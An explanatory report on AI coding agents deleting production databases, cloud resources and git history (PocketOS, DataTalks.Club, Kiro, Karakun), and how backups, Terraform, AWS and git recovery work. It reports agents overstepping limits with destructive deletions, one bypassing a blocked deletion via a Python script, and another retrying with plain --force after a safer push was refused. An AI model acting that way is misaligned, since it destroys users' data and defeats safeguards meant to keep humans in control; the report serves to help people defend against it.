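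A mistake in staging caused a loss in production because the token worked in both. Crane complains that every Railway token had complete power over a customer's systems. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab gives Railway's side, which is that the company already offered tokens limited to one workspace or one project, and Crane's had the widest scope available. He concedes that Railway's token page didn't make the choice obvious. A token limited to the staging environment would have prevented this deletion. But as Abdelwahab describes them, workspace and project tokens aren't limited to one kind of operation, so a token that could manage production's domains could also have deleted production's database.

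### From the old copy to the recovery

Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. More than 30 hours later, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. PocketOS had meanwhile restored its most recent usable backup, from three months earlier. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars they had booked, and the rental firms had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from calendars, confirmation emails and records from Stripe, a payment company. Firms that had signed up during the missing three months were absent from the restored database, but Stripe was still billing them. He expected that mismatch alone to take weeks to fix.

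On 27 April, Crane posted that Railway had recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the restoration as "apparently in full", and Abdelwahab says the customer has all its data back. Neither company appears to have explained what happened to bookings the rental firms entered in the old copy over the weekend. Somebody would have had to merge those bookings with the recovered database.

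The months of deleted data were recovered after about three days, so many early reports are wrong about the outcome. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* describes the deletion as "wiping out months of important consumer data". The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, lists "significant data loss".

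Both also give an outage of 30 hours, which seems to be a misreading. Crane gave 30 hours as the time he had waited for Railway's answer. His customers were working again on the old copy by the time he wrote, so the full interruption lasted less than 30 hours, but they were without recent data for longer. Crane's post, which gave the first version of the story, had 6 million views by 28 April, the day after he announced the recovery, according to NDTV's *Startup Founder Claims Claude AI Agent Wiped Company's Database* (2026).

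### Why Railway could restore what PocketOS could not

Crane blamed the way Railway stored its backups. He wrote that they were in the same volume as the data, and pointed to a line in Railway's documentation: "Wiping a volume deletes all backups." Customers had already discussed this risk on Railway's forum. In the thread *Is there a way to protect PG backups (from volume wipe)*, tlonny worried about accidentally wiping production while clearing test volumes, and another user suggested keeping a copy off site.

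Abdelwahab instead says that the agent's request triggered a cascading delete, in which removing one record also removes the records that belong to it. This made the backups "look unavailable" in Railway's dashboard. By his account, PocketOS lost the means to find and restore its backups rather than the data itself. He also says that Railway keeps "disaster backups" for every customer at another site, in case a disk or a whole data centre fails.

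He doesn't say which copy Railway used. It may have been the off-site one, or the ordinary backups may have remained on disk after their records disappeared. Either would explain the result, because Railway's engineers could reach storage that PocketOS couldn't see or request through the dashboard.

Railway gave other customers a different answer. On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, one customer reported using the same API call to delete one of two conflicting volumes and choosing the wrong one (antjanlaban, 2026, *Postgress volume lost*). A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent. A day later, another customer asked about three months of lost production data (mihaelgirotto01-ai, 2026, *Volume accidentally overwritten*). Railway's support bot answered that the company had no infrastructure-level snapshots beyond the backups customers set up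 themselves.

These replies are hard to reconcile with Railway keeping off-site copies for every customer. The support staff and the bot may have lacked information about the copies, or Railway may not normally use them to repair one customer's mistake. Publicity from Crane's post may also have led Railway to try harder, though nothing published proves it.

Something similar happened at AWS in 2025, according to the customer. Seuros' *AWS Restored My Account* describes 20 days in which support insisted that his data was "terminated". Two days after he published a complaint, an AWS employee contacted him and then escalated the case. His servers had only been stopped, and his database had a snapshot made four days after the supposed termination. Customers who are told that their data is gone should ask again at once, but they would be unwise to rely on a copy that they can't see, test or restore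 themselves.

### What delayed deletion now covers

Railway already had a protection that would have saved PocketOS, but only in its dashboard. When a user deleted a volume there, Railway waited 48 hours before removing it and emailed the user a link to restore it. Abdelwahab had explained in an earlier engineering post that the software delays deletion by default and calculates when to carry it out. Deletions through the API had neither the delay nor the email. Crane noticed the loss within minutes, so with the same delay he would have had nearly two days to cancel the deletion. After the incident, Railway applied the 48-hour delay to API deletions and also delayed the deletion of the backups.

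The delay is short for damage that nobody notices right away, and someone also has to read the email before it ends. If an agent deletes a volume at 17:00 on a Friday, the delay ends at 17:00 on Sunday, before most staff are back at work.

More seriously, the delay applies to deleting a volume but not to erasing the data on it. In May 2026, muckenhammer-create (2026) reported in *Production Data Loss* accidentally replacing a database volume, and was told that a deleted volume had the 48-hour window but that there was "no path forward" if the customer had wiped it. In September, pernorrgren, in *Volume data loss*, found every core table of a live application empty on a healthy volume, with no backups configured. Railway's bot replied that the company could not recover data lost in this way. An agent that runs TRUNCATE, as in the shop's accident, would not trigger the delay.

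A delayed deletion can also look like a failed one. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, meirelon kept repeating a delete command because the volume still appeared in the list, although Railway had already scheduled its removal. An agent that made the same mistake might try another method, such as wiping the volume, which cannot be undone.

### Shared storage and shared credentials

A single event can destroy both a backup and its original if it can reach both. The simplest case is shared storage. For example, Kaya and colleagues' agents destroyed a backup table in the same database as the original. The remedy is to store the backup elsewhere. Google Cloud's *About backups*, for instance, describes keeping backups in a "vault" independent of the volume, so a customer who loses the volume can restore them to a new one.

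An agent can delete backups held in separate storage if a production credential also works there. To prevent this, an organisation can keep its backups in a second account with different administrators, and let production add new copies but not delete old ones. Then an agent that finds a production token can't use it to delete the backups.

This separation is easy to undo. Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres*, a guide published after the incident, recommends a scheduled job that exports the database to a storage bucket. Railway says only such off-site exports survive the deletion of a volume or project. But in the guide's example, the customer creates the bucket in the same project as the database and gives the bucket's access keys to a service there. An agent with control of that project could probably read the keys and delete the exports too. Railway also lets customers send the exports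 to a store outside its platform, which is safer if the job's keys can only add files.

A developer can just as easily undo the separation between the accounts by storing the backup account's password in a file on the laptop where the agent runs. The agent may then find the password the way Crane's agent found the domain token.

### Shared deletion rules

The cascading delete at Railway needed no access to the backups, because the platform removed them along with the volume. At DataTalks.Club, an online course provider, automatic backups also disappeared with their database after an agent destroyed the provider's cloud resources. Platforms delete backups this way so that customers don't pay to store copies of systems they have removed.

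No account can alter or delete an immutable backup before a set date, so it should survive a cascading delete, a stolen administrator's password and an agent with every permission. Many organisations adopt immutable backups because ransomware operators often attack backups as well.

The lock has drawbacks. If the shop locks each nightly backup for 30 days and a customer asks it to erase her data, her records remain in the locked copies for up to a month. The shop also has to keep paying to store a locked backup until the lock expires, even if the backup is far larger than intended.

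The lock also does not guarantee that new backups arrive. Suppose an agent switches off the nightly backup job while trying to reduce costs. The existing copies are safe while locked, but they become outdated and their locks expire one by one. After 30 days the last lock has expired, and an ordinary clean-up script could delete the only copy left. An alert on any day without a new backup would give staff weeks to restart the job.

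### Shared provider

On 19 May 2026, less than a month after the PocketOS deletion, Railway's own databases went offline, along with its dashboard and API, in an outage that lasted about eight hours. According to *Incident Report* (Khanduri and De Arkland, 2026), Google Cloud had wrongly suspended Railway's account in an automated action that affected many customers. Google restored access to the account within ten minutes of Railway finding the cause, but the last disks came back almost an hour and a half later, and the dashboard and API were not fully working until about 04:00 UTC. Google did not publicly explain the suspension, according to InfoQ (2026).

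Railway's report mentions no lost data, but a customer who needed to restore a Railway backup that night would have had to wait, however well the backup was protected against deletion. The wait can be much longer. TechSpot's *Nine PBS lost access to 50TB of archives* (2026) describes a St. Louis broadcaster that spent much of the year trying to regain its archives after a data centre in Denver vanished, and is now suing the owner.

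A copy with a second provider protects against this, as it did for UniSuper, an Australian pension fund. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024) treats the fund's 2024 outage as a reason to have a "plan B". But the second provider has to be usable without the first. Railway also ran customers' applications on AWS and on its own machines, and these kept running through the suspension. However, the network found them through a service hosted at Google, so when its stored routes expired, users could no longer reach the applications.

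Customers can restore Railway's volume backups only into the same project and environment, so copying them to another company would be little use. A database export made with PostgreSQL's own tools can be restored anywhere that runs PostgreSQL. The export costs extra to transfer and store, and it doesn't protect against an agent that has the credentials for both providers.

An offline copy, such as a disk in a cupboard, avoids all four shared causes. An agent can't use a token to delete it, and a provider can't suspend access to it. But the copy can be out of date, because somebody has to connect the disk and copy the data by hand. If the shop does this every Friday, it can lose up to a week of orders, and if it forgets for a few weeks, it would be in the same position as PocketOS. An agent could also damage the copy while the disk is connected, so no agent should be running on that computer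 at the time.

### The Swedish television season

All of these protections depend on the backup having worked in the first place. In October 2026, the Swedish channel TV4 postponed a season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige* from 22 November to 2027 because the edited episodes were gone. The newspaper Aftonbladet, citing anonymous sources, reported that the production company Mastiff had given an AI agent access to its server and that the agent had deleted the finished season. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent reportedly deletes full season of Swedish TV show* repeats the newspaper's estimate that several hundred days of work were lost.

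TV4 disputes the agent's role. The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge* reports that TV4 first said it knew nothing about an AI agent. Its programme director, Mia Lindqvist, then denied that an agent had acted on its own, which left open whether an employee had been using one. At about 15:00 the same day, TV4 announced that its investigation had found human error at Mastiff, "not AI". Mastiff's chief executive declined to comment.

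The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* ends by stating as fact that the agent wiped the season, although the article reports TV4's denial. Observator News' *Un sezon întreg al unui reality-show, pierdut înainte de premieră* adds that TV4's own news department had at first carried the claim about AI. TV4 has not published its investigation, and both TV4 and anyone at Mastiff who talked to the newspaper have an interest in how the story is told. The evidence so far is too weak to count this as a deletion by an agent.

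The backup's failure is better established. Lindqvist called it the main problem, and Digital Trends' *A TV show’s entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent* reports that the raw footage survived. The editors can therefore remake the season with months of work. Nobody has claimed that the deletion also removed the backup. If the backup had already stopped working, a separate account or a lock would have had nothing to protect, and a person who deleted the files by mistake would have done the same damage.

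## Which deletions of cloud resources and encryption keys are permanent?

On the night of 26 February 2026, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, deleted the network, servers and live database of DataTalks.Club, an online course provider. The database's automatic backups disappeared with it. The founder, Alexey Grigorev, could rebuild the network and servers from the files that described them, but those files didn't contain the two and a half years of students' homework stored in the database. He got the homework back only because AWS still held a snapshot that he could not see.

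The agent deleted everything with Terraform, an infrastructure-as-code tool from HashiCorp. Such tools read files that describe servers, databases and networks, then create, change or destroy the real ones to match.

### How Terraform decides what to destroy

A Terraform project has a configuration, which describes the resources that should exist, and a state file, which records which real resource each configuration entry refers to. In an example from HashiCorp's *Purpose of Terraform State*, the state file links an entry called "foo" to the server with ID i-abcd1234. Before each operation, Terraform updates the state file to match the real resources, according to HashiCorp's *State*. But it checks only the resources already listed in the file, so it can't find a database that is missing from it.

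The main command, `terraform apply`, compares the configuration with the updated state. HashiCorp's *lifecycle reference* describes how it handles the differences:

- it creates a resource that is in the configuration but not in the state;
- it destroys a resource that is in the state but no longer in the configuration;
- it updates a resource whose settings have changed, or destroys and re-creates it if the cloud service can't make the change in place.

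The command `terraform destroy` deletes everything listed in the state file and nothing else, according to a HashiCorp tutorial. It is useful for removing temporary test systems, but HashiCorp's *terraform destroy command* notes that people typically won't want to destroy long-lived objects in production.

Suppose the shop describes its database and two servers in Terraform. What each command does depends on which state file is in the folder:

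| State file | `terraform apply` | `terraform destroy` |
|---|---|---|
| Up to date | Changes nothing | Deletes the live database and servers |
| Missing or empty | Tries to create a second database and two more servers | Deletes nothing |
| An old copy | Creates whatever the copy lacks and the configuration includes | Deletes every resource in the copy that still exists |

A missing state file leads to duplicate resources, which cost money but don't affect the live system. An old state file is more dangerous because the IDs in it stay valid for as long as the resources exist.

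By default, Terraform keeps the state file in the folder where someone ran it, so a developer who copies only the configuration to a new laptop starts with no state. HashiCorp recommends storing the file remotely so that everyone works from the same copy.

### The deletion at DataTalks.Club

In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, Grigorev describes moving a second project's website to AWS. The agent advised him to keep it separate from the course platform, but he added it to the platform's Terraform project to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

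Grigorev had recently changed computers, and the Terraform state file was still on the old one. So when the agent ran Terraform at about 22:00, it began to build a second copy of everything. Grigorev says in a later interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, that the plan listed about a hundred new resources when he expected five or six. He was running the agent in a mode that skips permission prompts, so it was already applying the plan when he noticed this. He stopped it after it had created some of the duplicates.

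Grigorev told the agent to find the duplicates and delete only those, using AWS's command-line tool. Meanwhile, he copied an archive of his Terraform folder from the old computer and pointed the agent to it so it could compare the two sets of resources. He didn't notice when the agent unpacked the archive and replaced the new state file with the old one. The agent then proposed `terraform destroy` as "cleaner and simpler" than deleting resources with the command-line tool, and Grigorev let it go ahead.

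The proposal would have been reasonable with the new state file, which listed the duplicates. The old file listed the production database, private network, application cluster and load balancers, and the machine Grigorev used to connect to them. It didn't list the duplicates, because he had saved it before they existed. The command deleted the live system and probably left any remaining duplicates untouched.

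Fortune (2026) traces the deletion to a small setup mistake on the new laptop. That mistake alone would have left Grigorev with some duplicate resources and a larger bill. Production was at risk only once the old state file was back in the folder. Anyone who read Terraform's plan carefully would have seen the production database among the resources to delete, but according to Grigorev's timeline, the command ran with automatic approval.

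### How AWS recovered the data

AWS took a snapshot of the database every night at 02:00, so Grigorev expected only a short outage. Then he found no snapshots in his AWS console. The event log recorded that day's backup, but clicking on it opened nothing.

Around midnight he upgraded to a support plan that promised a reply within an hour and added about 10% to his AWS bill. Support answered in about 40 minutes and confirmed that the request was to delete the database and all its snapshots. The staff also found a snapshot that his console did not show. They returned it to his account at about 22:00 the next day, and he created a new database from it. The table of students' answers had 1,943,200 rows.

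Grigorev describes this as a complete restoration. But if AWS returned the 02:00 snapshot, it was 21 hours old when the agent deleted the database, and students may have submitted work in between. He gives no row count from before the deletion and doesn't mention any missing submissions.

Grigorev spent most of the outage waiting for AWS. He now runs a nightly job that builds a database from the latest automatic backup and tests it with a simple query. Building the database takes 20 to 30 minutes, so he could probably have restored the data within about an hour if a backup had survived in his own account.

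Grigorev has also moved the state file to S3, AWS's object storage, and given the second website its own Terraform project. Storing the file centrally prevents the duplicate resources that a missing file causes. It doesn't make `terraform destroy` safer, because every computer that uses the project now has a state file listing the production resources. He therefore reviews each plan and runs the commands himself.

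### Thirteen hours without a cost report

While he waited for the data, Grigorev rebuilt the servers and network with Terraform, which he says went relatively quickly. A rebuild can take much longer. In December 2025, AWS had a 13-hour outage that the Financial Times attributed to Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had let Kiro make changes to the system, and that Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment".

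Amazon confirms that AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, had an outage in one region in mainland China, but it disputes the cause. In a public rebuttal, Amazon blames a misconfigured role (a set of permissions) and argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or with manual work. The company also told the Financial Times that the engineer had broader permissions than expected and that the involvement of AI tools was a coincidence.

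Amazon accepts that someone was using an AI tool and had too much access, and in its rebuttal it does not specifically deny that Kiro deleted the environment. Amazon has a good case about the missing safeguard, because a role with narrower permissions would have prevented the deletion regardless of who or what requested it. But that doesn't show that an engineer with the same role would have chosen to delete the environment. Amazon has since required a second person to review production access.

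The newspaper's sources also described a second outage, involving another Amazon tool, Q Developer. Amazon first said this incident had not affected a customer-facing AWS service, then in its rebuttal called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false".

No account mentions lost data, and Amazon says the event did not affect its storage or database services. Amazon therefore seems to have spent the 13 hours on something it could rebuild. The 13-hour figure comes only from the newspaper's sources, and Amazon has not published its own figure. Its spokesperson called the disruption brief, according to Palyekar, Sultan and Ghosh, reporting for Reuters.

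### What AWS deletes by default

A configuration can recreate a database but not its rows. Recovering the rows depends on what the cloud provider keeps after a deletion, and AWS's rules differ by type of copy. The database rules below cover RDS, AWS's managed database service, and come from AWS's *Deleting a DB instance*, *DeleteDBInstance* and *Retaining automated backups*. The object storage entry follows Grigorev's description of his new backups.

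| Resource | What happens by default | How long recovery is possible | What changes this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managed database | Deletion removes all its data | Perhaps six days, through AWS support | Deletion protection blocks the request |
| Automated backups | The API (the interface for programs) deletes them with the database | If the customer keeps them, until their retention period ends | An option to retain them; copies in another region survive anyway |
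| Final snapshot | The API makes one just before the deletion | No time limit | An option to skip it |
| Manual snapshots | They stay when the database goes | Until someone deletes them | A separate deletion |
| Disks under RDS Custom, which runs on servers in the customer's account | AWS deletes them permanently with the database | AWS gives no period | A separate copy made beforehand |
| Object storage (S3) | Nobody can delete a bucket before emptying it | Older versions of files remain if versioning is on | Versioning |
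| Encryption key | It stops working at once, and AWS deletes it after 30 days | Until the waiting period ends | A waiting period of 7 to 30 days |

AWS's documentation is not fully consistent about which deletions are permanent. The API reference says that deleted automated backups "can't be recovered", but the user guide tells customers who deleted a database by mistake to contact support immediately, because recovery might be possible for up to six days. Grigorev's experience fits the guide. Six days is three times the 48 hours that Railway allows for a deleted volume, but AWS does not guarantee recovery, and customers have to know to ask for it.

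AWS's documentation is also inconsistent about what happens to a deleted RDS database's automated backups. A support article says RDS keeps them for the configured retention period, but the API reference says RDS removes them immediately by default. An administrator who had read only the article might assume the backups would remain and let an agent delete a database.

A database's protection also depends on how it was created. AWS turns deletion protection on by default for databases created in its web console. In Terraform the default is off, according to a copy of the documentation published by OpenFabr. GitLab engineers note in *Turn off delete_automated_backups on RDS instances* that Terraform also deletes automated backups along with the database by default, and they propose reversing this in case Terraform ever deletes a database by accident. So if an agent creates the shop's database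 through Terraform with the default settings, the database has less protection than one an employee creates in the console.

Keeping both a final snapshot and the retained automated backups protects against more kinds of mistake than keeping either alone. The final snapshot lasts longer, but it preserves the database only as it was at the moment of deletion. If an agent empties the customer table at 14:05 and deletes the database at 14:20, the snapshot contains an empty customer table. The retained automated backups include the transaction logs, so they can restore the database to 14:04 until they expire.

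### Two settings that block a deletion

Grigorev has since switched on one protection in Terraform and another in AWS. The Terraform protection is a line called `prevent_destroy`. While this line is in a resource's configuration, Terraform rejects any plan that would destroy the resource. It would have stopped the command at DataTalks.Club if the configuration in the folder had included it.

Terraform's `prevent_destroy` setting stops protecting a resource once somebody removes the resource's entry from the configuration. Terraform does not save the setting in the state file, so if an agent deletes a database's entry while tidying up and then runs `terraform apply`, Terraform destroys the real database. HashiCorp gives these steps as the way to destroy a single resource.

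Renaming the entry can have the same effect. If an agent changes the entry's name from "db" to "customer_db", the state file still lists the database under "db", so Terraform treats "db" as removed and "customer_db" as new. It would plan to destroy the existing database and create an empty one. Developers can tell Terraform that an entry has only been renamed, but the agent would have to know to do that.

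HashiCorp recommends using `prevent_destroy` sparingly because it also blocks some legitimate changes, such as those that require replacing the database. A developer who removes the rule to make one of these changes may forget to put it back. The rule also has no effect outside Terraform, so an agent can still delete the database with AWS's command-line tool, which Grigorev's agent was already using on the duplicates.

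AWS's deletion protection covers that route because AWS itself refuses the request, wherever it comes from. But anyone with permission to modify the database can turn the protection off with one command, without causing an outage. Grigorev says the setting adds friction. That will often make a person stop and think, but an agent may treat the refusal as another error to fix. He recounts a social media post about Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which had a deletion command blocked and then deleted the files with a Python script it wrote. The story is second-hand, but it is a good reason to give an agent an account that cannot change the protection.

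Neither setting protects the rows inside a database, so both could have been on during the shop's accident without making any difference.

### Deleting the key instead of the data

Deleting an encryption key can do more damage than deleting a database, because the same key may protect the database and all its backups. Encryption turns data into ciphertext, which nobody can read without the key. If the shop encrypts its disk, its snapshots and the copies in its second account under one key, losing that key makes all of them unreadable, even though the files still exist. Making the backups immutable doesn't help, because that only preserves the ciphertext.

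AWS's Key Management Service (KMS) holds encryption keys for customers. AWS says that deleting a KMS key is irreversible, except for some keys that have a replica in another region or that the customer originally imported. Even a customer who kept the secret material of an imported key may be unable to use it to recover data. AWS ties each ciphertext made with a symmetric key, which both encrypts and decrypts, to details unique to that key, so a new key made from the same material can't decrypt the old data. AWS also doesn't track what a customer has encrypted under a key, so staff have to check records of past use to work out what a deletion would affect.

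For these reasons AWS does not delete a key immediately. The default wait is 30 days, but whoever requests the deletion can choose any period from 7 to 30 days. AWS's *Use ScheduleKeyDeletion* shows the waiting period as an ordinary option in the command, so an agent could choose 7 days. A separate AWS service for keys used in card payments has a default wait of 7 days and allows 3 to 180 days.

A KMS key that is waiting for deletion can't encrypt or decrypt anything, but a mistaken deletion request often isn't obvious right away. Many systems use the KMS key only to unlock a second key, called the data key, which they use for everyday encryption. A server that has already unlocked its data key may keep running until it needs the KMS key again.

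Suppose the shop runs PostgreSQL on an encrypted disk, and an agent that is removing unused resources schedules the key's deletion with a seven-day wait:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 June, 10:00 | The agent schedules the deletion. The shop's website keeps working. |
| 4 June | A developer tries to restore a snapshot and gets an error. If she traces it to the key, she can cancel the deletion and make sure the key is enabled, and every copy is readable again. |
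| 8 June, 10:00 | The seven days end. AWS may take up to 24 hours more to delete the key, after which nobody can get it back. |
| 12 June | The server restarts and cannot unlock its disk. The shop has permanently lost the database and every backup encrypted under the key. |

With the default wait, the developer would have had until 1 July to cancel the deletion. The shop may be able to save its data even after 8 June, because the running server can still read it and the staff could export it under a new key. They would have to know not to restart the server first.

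AWS lets customers set an alarm for attempts to use a key while it is waiting to be deleted. In this example the alarm would not have gone off until 4 June, because the running server didn't need the KMS key. AWS also writes a log entry when someone schedules a deletion, so an alert on that entry would have reached the staff on 1 June.

Key pairs are harder to monitor. People outside the company may hold the public key, which encrypts data that only the private key can decrypt. After the private key is deleted, they can keep encrypting and sending data that nobody will be able to read. They will see no error, and AWS's alarms and logs can't detect that they are still using the public key.

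The shop can reduce the risk by letting agents disable keys but not delete them, since disabling a key is reversible. It can also use keys that AWS manages, which customers cannot delete. If it prefers its own keys, it should encrypt at least one backup with a different key that the agent's account cannot access.

None of the agents at Replit, Supabase, PocketOS or DataTalks.Club destroyed an encryption key. The API keys lost in the Supabase reset don't encrypt data. Four incidents are too few to show that agents rarely delete keys, and staff who cancelled a key's deletion during the waiting period would have little reason to report it publicly.

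## What can be recovered after an agent overwrites git history or deletes files?

Committed code is often easier to recover than a database because git keeps old versions and most git commands don't remove them. When an agent resets a project to an earlier state, the missing commits are usually still on the disk, and a developer who knows how to find them can restore them in minutes. But if nobody committed a file, an agent can permanently delete it with one command, and the undo features in coding agents may not restore it because they don't record every kind of deletion.

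### How git stores commits

Git keeps a project's history as objects in a hidden folder called `.git`. Some objects hold a file's contents, and others list the files in a folder. A commit is an object that refers to the list for the whole project and to the previous commit, called its parent. Git names each object with a hash, a string of characters calculated from the object's contents. Changing one letter of a file therefore produces a new object with a new name and leaves the old object unchanged.

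A branch is only a pointer to its latest commit, stored as that commit's hash. Each new commit on the branch moves the pointer forward. To show the branch's history, git starts at the latest commit and follows each commit back to its parent.

Two commands can move a branch backward. On a developer's own computer, `git reset --hard` points the branch at an earlier commit and makes the files match it. A force push replaces the branch's history on a shared server with the sender's version. Git normally rejects a push that would drop commits from the server's branch, but the `--force` option overrides this check. The commits dropped by either command still exist, but they are hidden because no branch leads to them.

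### Recovering three hidden commits

Suppose an online shop's main branch has five commits. A sets up the site, B adds the basket, C adds discount codes, D corrects a tax calculation and E adds gift cards. The discount codes are faulty, so a developer asks an AI agent to remove them. The agent resets the branch to B and force-pushes it, which removes the tax correction and gift cards from the branch along with the discount codes.

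The developer can restore all three commits from the same computer:

1. She runs `git reflog`, which lists the commits that her copy of the project has recently pointed to. The newest entry is the reset to B. The entry below it gives the hash of E, say 5e1c9a2.
2. She runs `git branch rescue 5e1c9a2`, which creates a new branch pointing at E. This also brings back D and C, because E leads to D and D leads to C.
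3. She merges the rescue branch into main and pushes. She doesn't need to force the push, because E's history already includes B.

If a colleague has added a new commit, F, on top of B since the accident, the merge combines F with the restored work. Forcing main back to E instead would remove F from main's history. To remove only the discount codes, the agent should have used `git revert`, which adds a commit that undoes C and keeps everything else.

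The reflog is local, so a fresh copy of the project doesn't include it. If the agent was working on a temporary cloud machine that no longer exists, the shop has to find E somewhere else. A colleague whose copy includes E can push it. If her copy stops at D, she can restore C and D but not the gift cards. ludoonus's *Recovering When an AI Coding Agent Breaks Something* also suggests checking the servers that run a project's automatic tests, since they download copies of the code. Its first advice is to assess the state of the project before changing anything.

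### How long hidden commits last

Git occasionally runs garbage collection, which deletes objects that nothing refers to. A reflog entry counts as a reference, so hidden commits are safe until their entries expire. For commits that the branch no longer includes, such as E after the reset, entries expire after 30 days by default, a limit set by `gc.reflogExpireUnreachable`. *When an AI Coding Agent Destroys Your Repo*, a software vendor's guide, gives the default as 90 days, which is correct only for commits still on the branch. Once the entries expire, garbage collection can delete the commits if their objects are more than two weeks old. The shop therefore has about a month to create the rescue branch, which removes the deadline.

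An agent can also delete hidden commits immediately. In *How I recovered code that Claude lost*, buildersitch describes asking Claude Code to remove a file from a project's entire history. The agent made a backup branch, then ran `git filter-repo`, a tool for rewriting history, with `--force` to skip its safety check. The tool rewrote every branch, including the backup, and ran garbage collection. Only 7 of about 32 commits remained, and the developer had never pushed the project to GitHub.

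The backup failed because it was in the same repository (git's store for one project) as the original, much like the backup tables that Kaya and colleagues' agents deleted. A copy outside the repository would have survived. The command `git bundle` can make such a copy as a single file.

buildersitch recovered the files in a few hours, most of them completely, from Claude Code's session logs, which contained the text of the agent's edits and the files it had read. Recovering the git history took three more days and a new tool that replays the logged commands. On three projects whose originals still existed, the tool succeeded in eight of nine runs. It works only for projects that Claude Code wrote from start to finish, because the logs don't contain edits made in another program.

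### The Jenkins force push of 2013

A much larger accident shows what recovery involves when many people share the code. On 10 November 2013, a developer on Jenkins, an open-source program for building and testing software, started a code review server with a wrong setting. According to *Summary Report* (Kawaguchi, 2013), the server treated GitHub as a mirror of the developer's local folder, which held 186 repositories he had downloaded about two months earlier. The server force-pushed all of them, which moved their branches on GitHub back to the older commits.

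GitHub still had the newer commits, but finding where each branch had pointed was difficult because git doesn't keep earlier versions of branch pointers as it does with files. The server's reflog would have listed those earlier positions, but GitHub does not let its customers read it.

The Jenkins developers recovered commits from several other sources. Some developers pushed their own up-to-date copies, which repaired most of the popular affected plugins within 24 hours. This didn't work for some plugins with several maintainers, because none of them could be sure of having the latest commit. GitHub's support staff restored most of the remaining branches. The developers then wrote a script that worked out the correct commits from GitHub's public record of activity, and it found about a dozen branches that support had missed. Milanesio (2013), who had made the accidental push, discovered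 that he could use GitHub's website to create a branch from an old commit hash, which made the hidden commits available again.

Jenkins had recovered every commit by the middle of the following week. A year later, Chef (2014), which makes server configuration software, reported a smaller accident. Somebody force-pushed another branch over the main one, and other people's proposed changes then included unrelated differences. Chef's developers returned the branch to its correct state and added the commits that belonged there.

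Kawaguchi wrote after the accident that the Jenkins project would develop a script to record every branch update, so it could reverse bad pushes more systematically. He also recommended that teams with their own git server turn on its reflog. Teams on GitHub still depend partly on GitHub support. According to the vendor's guide, GitHub can restore a deleted repository for 90 days, but the guide gives no such period for commits hidden by a force push.

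### Have agents overwritten shared history?

There appear to be only two accounts of an agent force-pushing over other people's commits, and neither is well documented. In *Prevent Claude Code Force-Push to Main*, yurukusa says that Claude Code force-pushed to a team's main branch at 3 a.m. and that the team found the rewritten history in the morning. The account is second-hand, and the page promotes a tool for blocking such pushes. In *Concurrent autoiter sessions force-pushed each other*, 孫 reports that one agent session overwrote another's commits and removed four files, or 30 minutes of work. But the commands in the post are ordinary pushes, not force-pushes, and git would normally have rejected the second one.

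The best-documented damage to a shared branch came from ordinary pushes. A developer writing for Karakun (2026) asked Claude Code for a script to clean up a settings file. The agent's test ran the script for real and pushed broken settings to the main branches of two repositories. The agent tried to undo this in a shallow clone, a copy that contains only the latest commit. With no earlier commit to compare against, git treated the latest one as having created every file, so undoing it deleted them all. The agent pushed the deletion without checking it, and one branch lost 151 files and the other 723.

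The agent then downloaded full copies and restored both branches before telling the developer. This was fairly easy because an ordinary push only adds commits, so the earlier ones were still in the branch. But one of the deletions had started an automatic deployment of a live website. The build failed, so the hosting service kept the old version online. If the build had succeeded, visitors could have seen an empty site until someone deployed the restored code.

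Two weeks later, in another repository, the same developer's agent tried `--force-with-lease`, which allows a force push only if the server's branch is still where the local copy last recorded it. Git rejected the push, and the agent immediately repeated it with plain `--force`. The second push replaced only a commit of the agent's own, so nobody lost anything.

The safer option can also discard commits. Downloading the latest state of the server updates the local record, so the check passes even if nobody has looked at the new commits or added them to the local branch. When the developer tested this, the push discarded two commits. Adding `--force-if-includes` prevents this by making git check that the local branch has at some point included the server's latest commit.

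Branch protection is a server rule that refuses direct or forced pushes to a branch, so it doesn't depend on the agent choosing the right option. However, agents usually push with the developer's credentials, so if the developer can bypass the rule, the agent can too. Written instructions are weaker. When the Karakun developer told the agent to use a separate branch and then staged an emergency, it still pushed its fix to main in 2 of 7 runs, though both fixes were correct.

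An agent can also break a repaired branch again. *When an Agent Deletes Itself*, by timetobuildbob, describes an agent that pushed a destructive commit and a person who removed it by resetting the branch. The agent's next session had no record of the reset and could push the bad commit again from its own copy of the repository. After a recovery, the team should therefore update or delete the agent's working copy.

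### What git never held

Git can restore only content it has stored. It has no copy of text that is still unsaved in an editor, or of changes that are saved to disk but not staged. Staging a file with `git add` selects its current version for the next commit and stores the contents in git. If a reset then removes the staged change, `git fsck --lost-found` may find the text, but not the file's name.

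Untracked files are ones that nobody has ever added to git. Developers also tell git to ignore certain files, such as passwords, large data sets and small local databases. Different commands endanger different parts of a project:

| Action | Commits | Uncommitted edits to tracked files | Untracked files |
|---|---|---|---|
| `git reset --hard` to an older commit | Hidden, but in the reflog | Lost, except that staged text may survive | Kept, unless they are in the way of a restored file |
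| `git checkout -- .` | Kept | Unstaged edits lost, staged ones kept | Kept |
| `git clean -fd` | Kept | Kept | Lost; ignored files also go if the command includes `-x` |
| `git push --force` | Hidden on the server | Kept | Kept |
| Deleting the `.git` folder | Lost on this computer, with the reflog | The files stay, but git can't show what changed | Kept |

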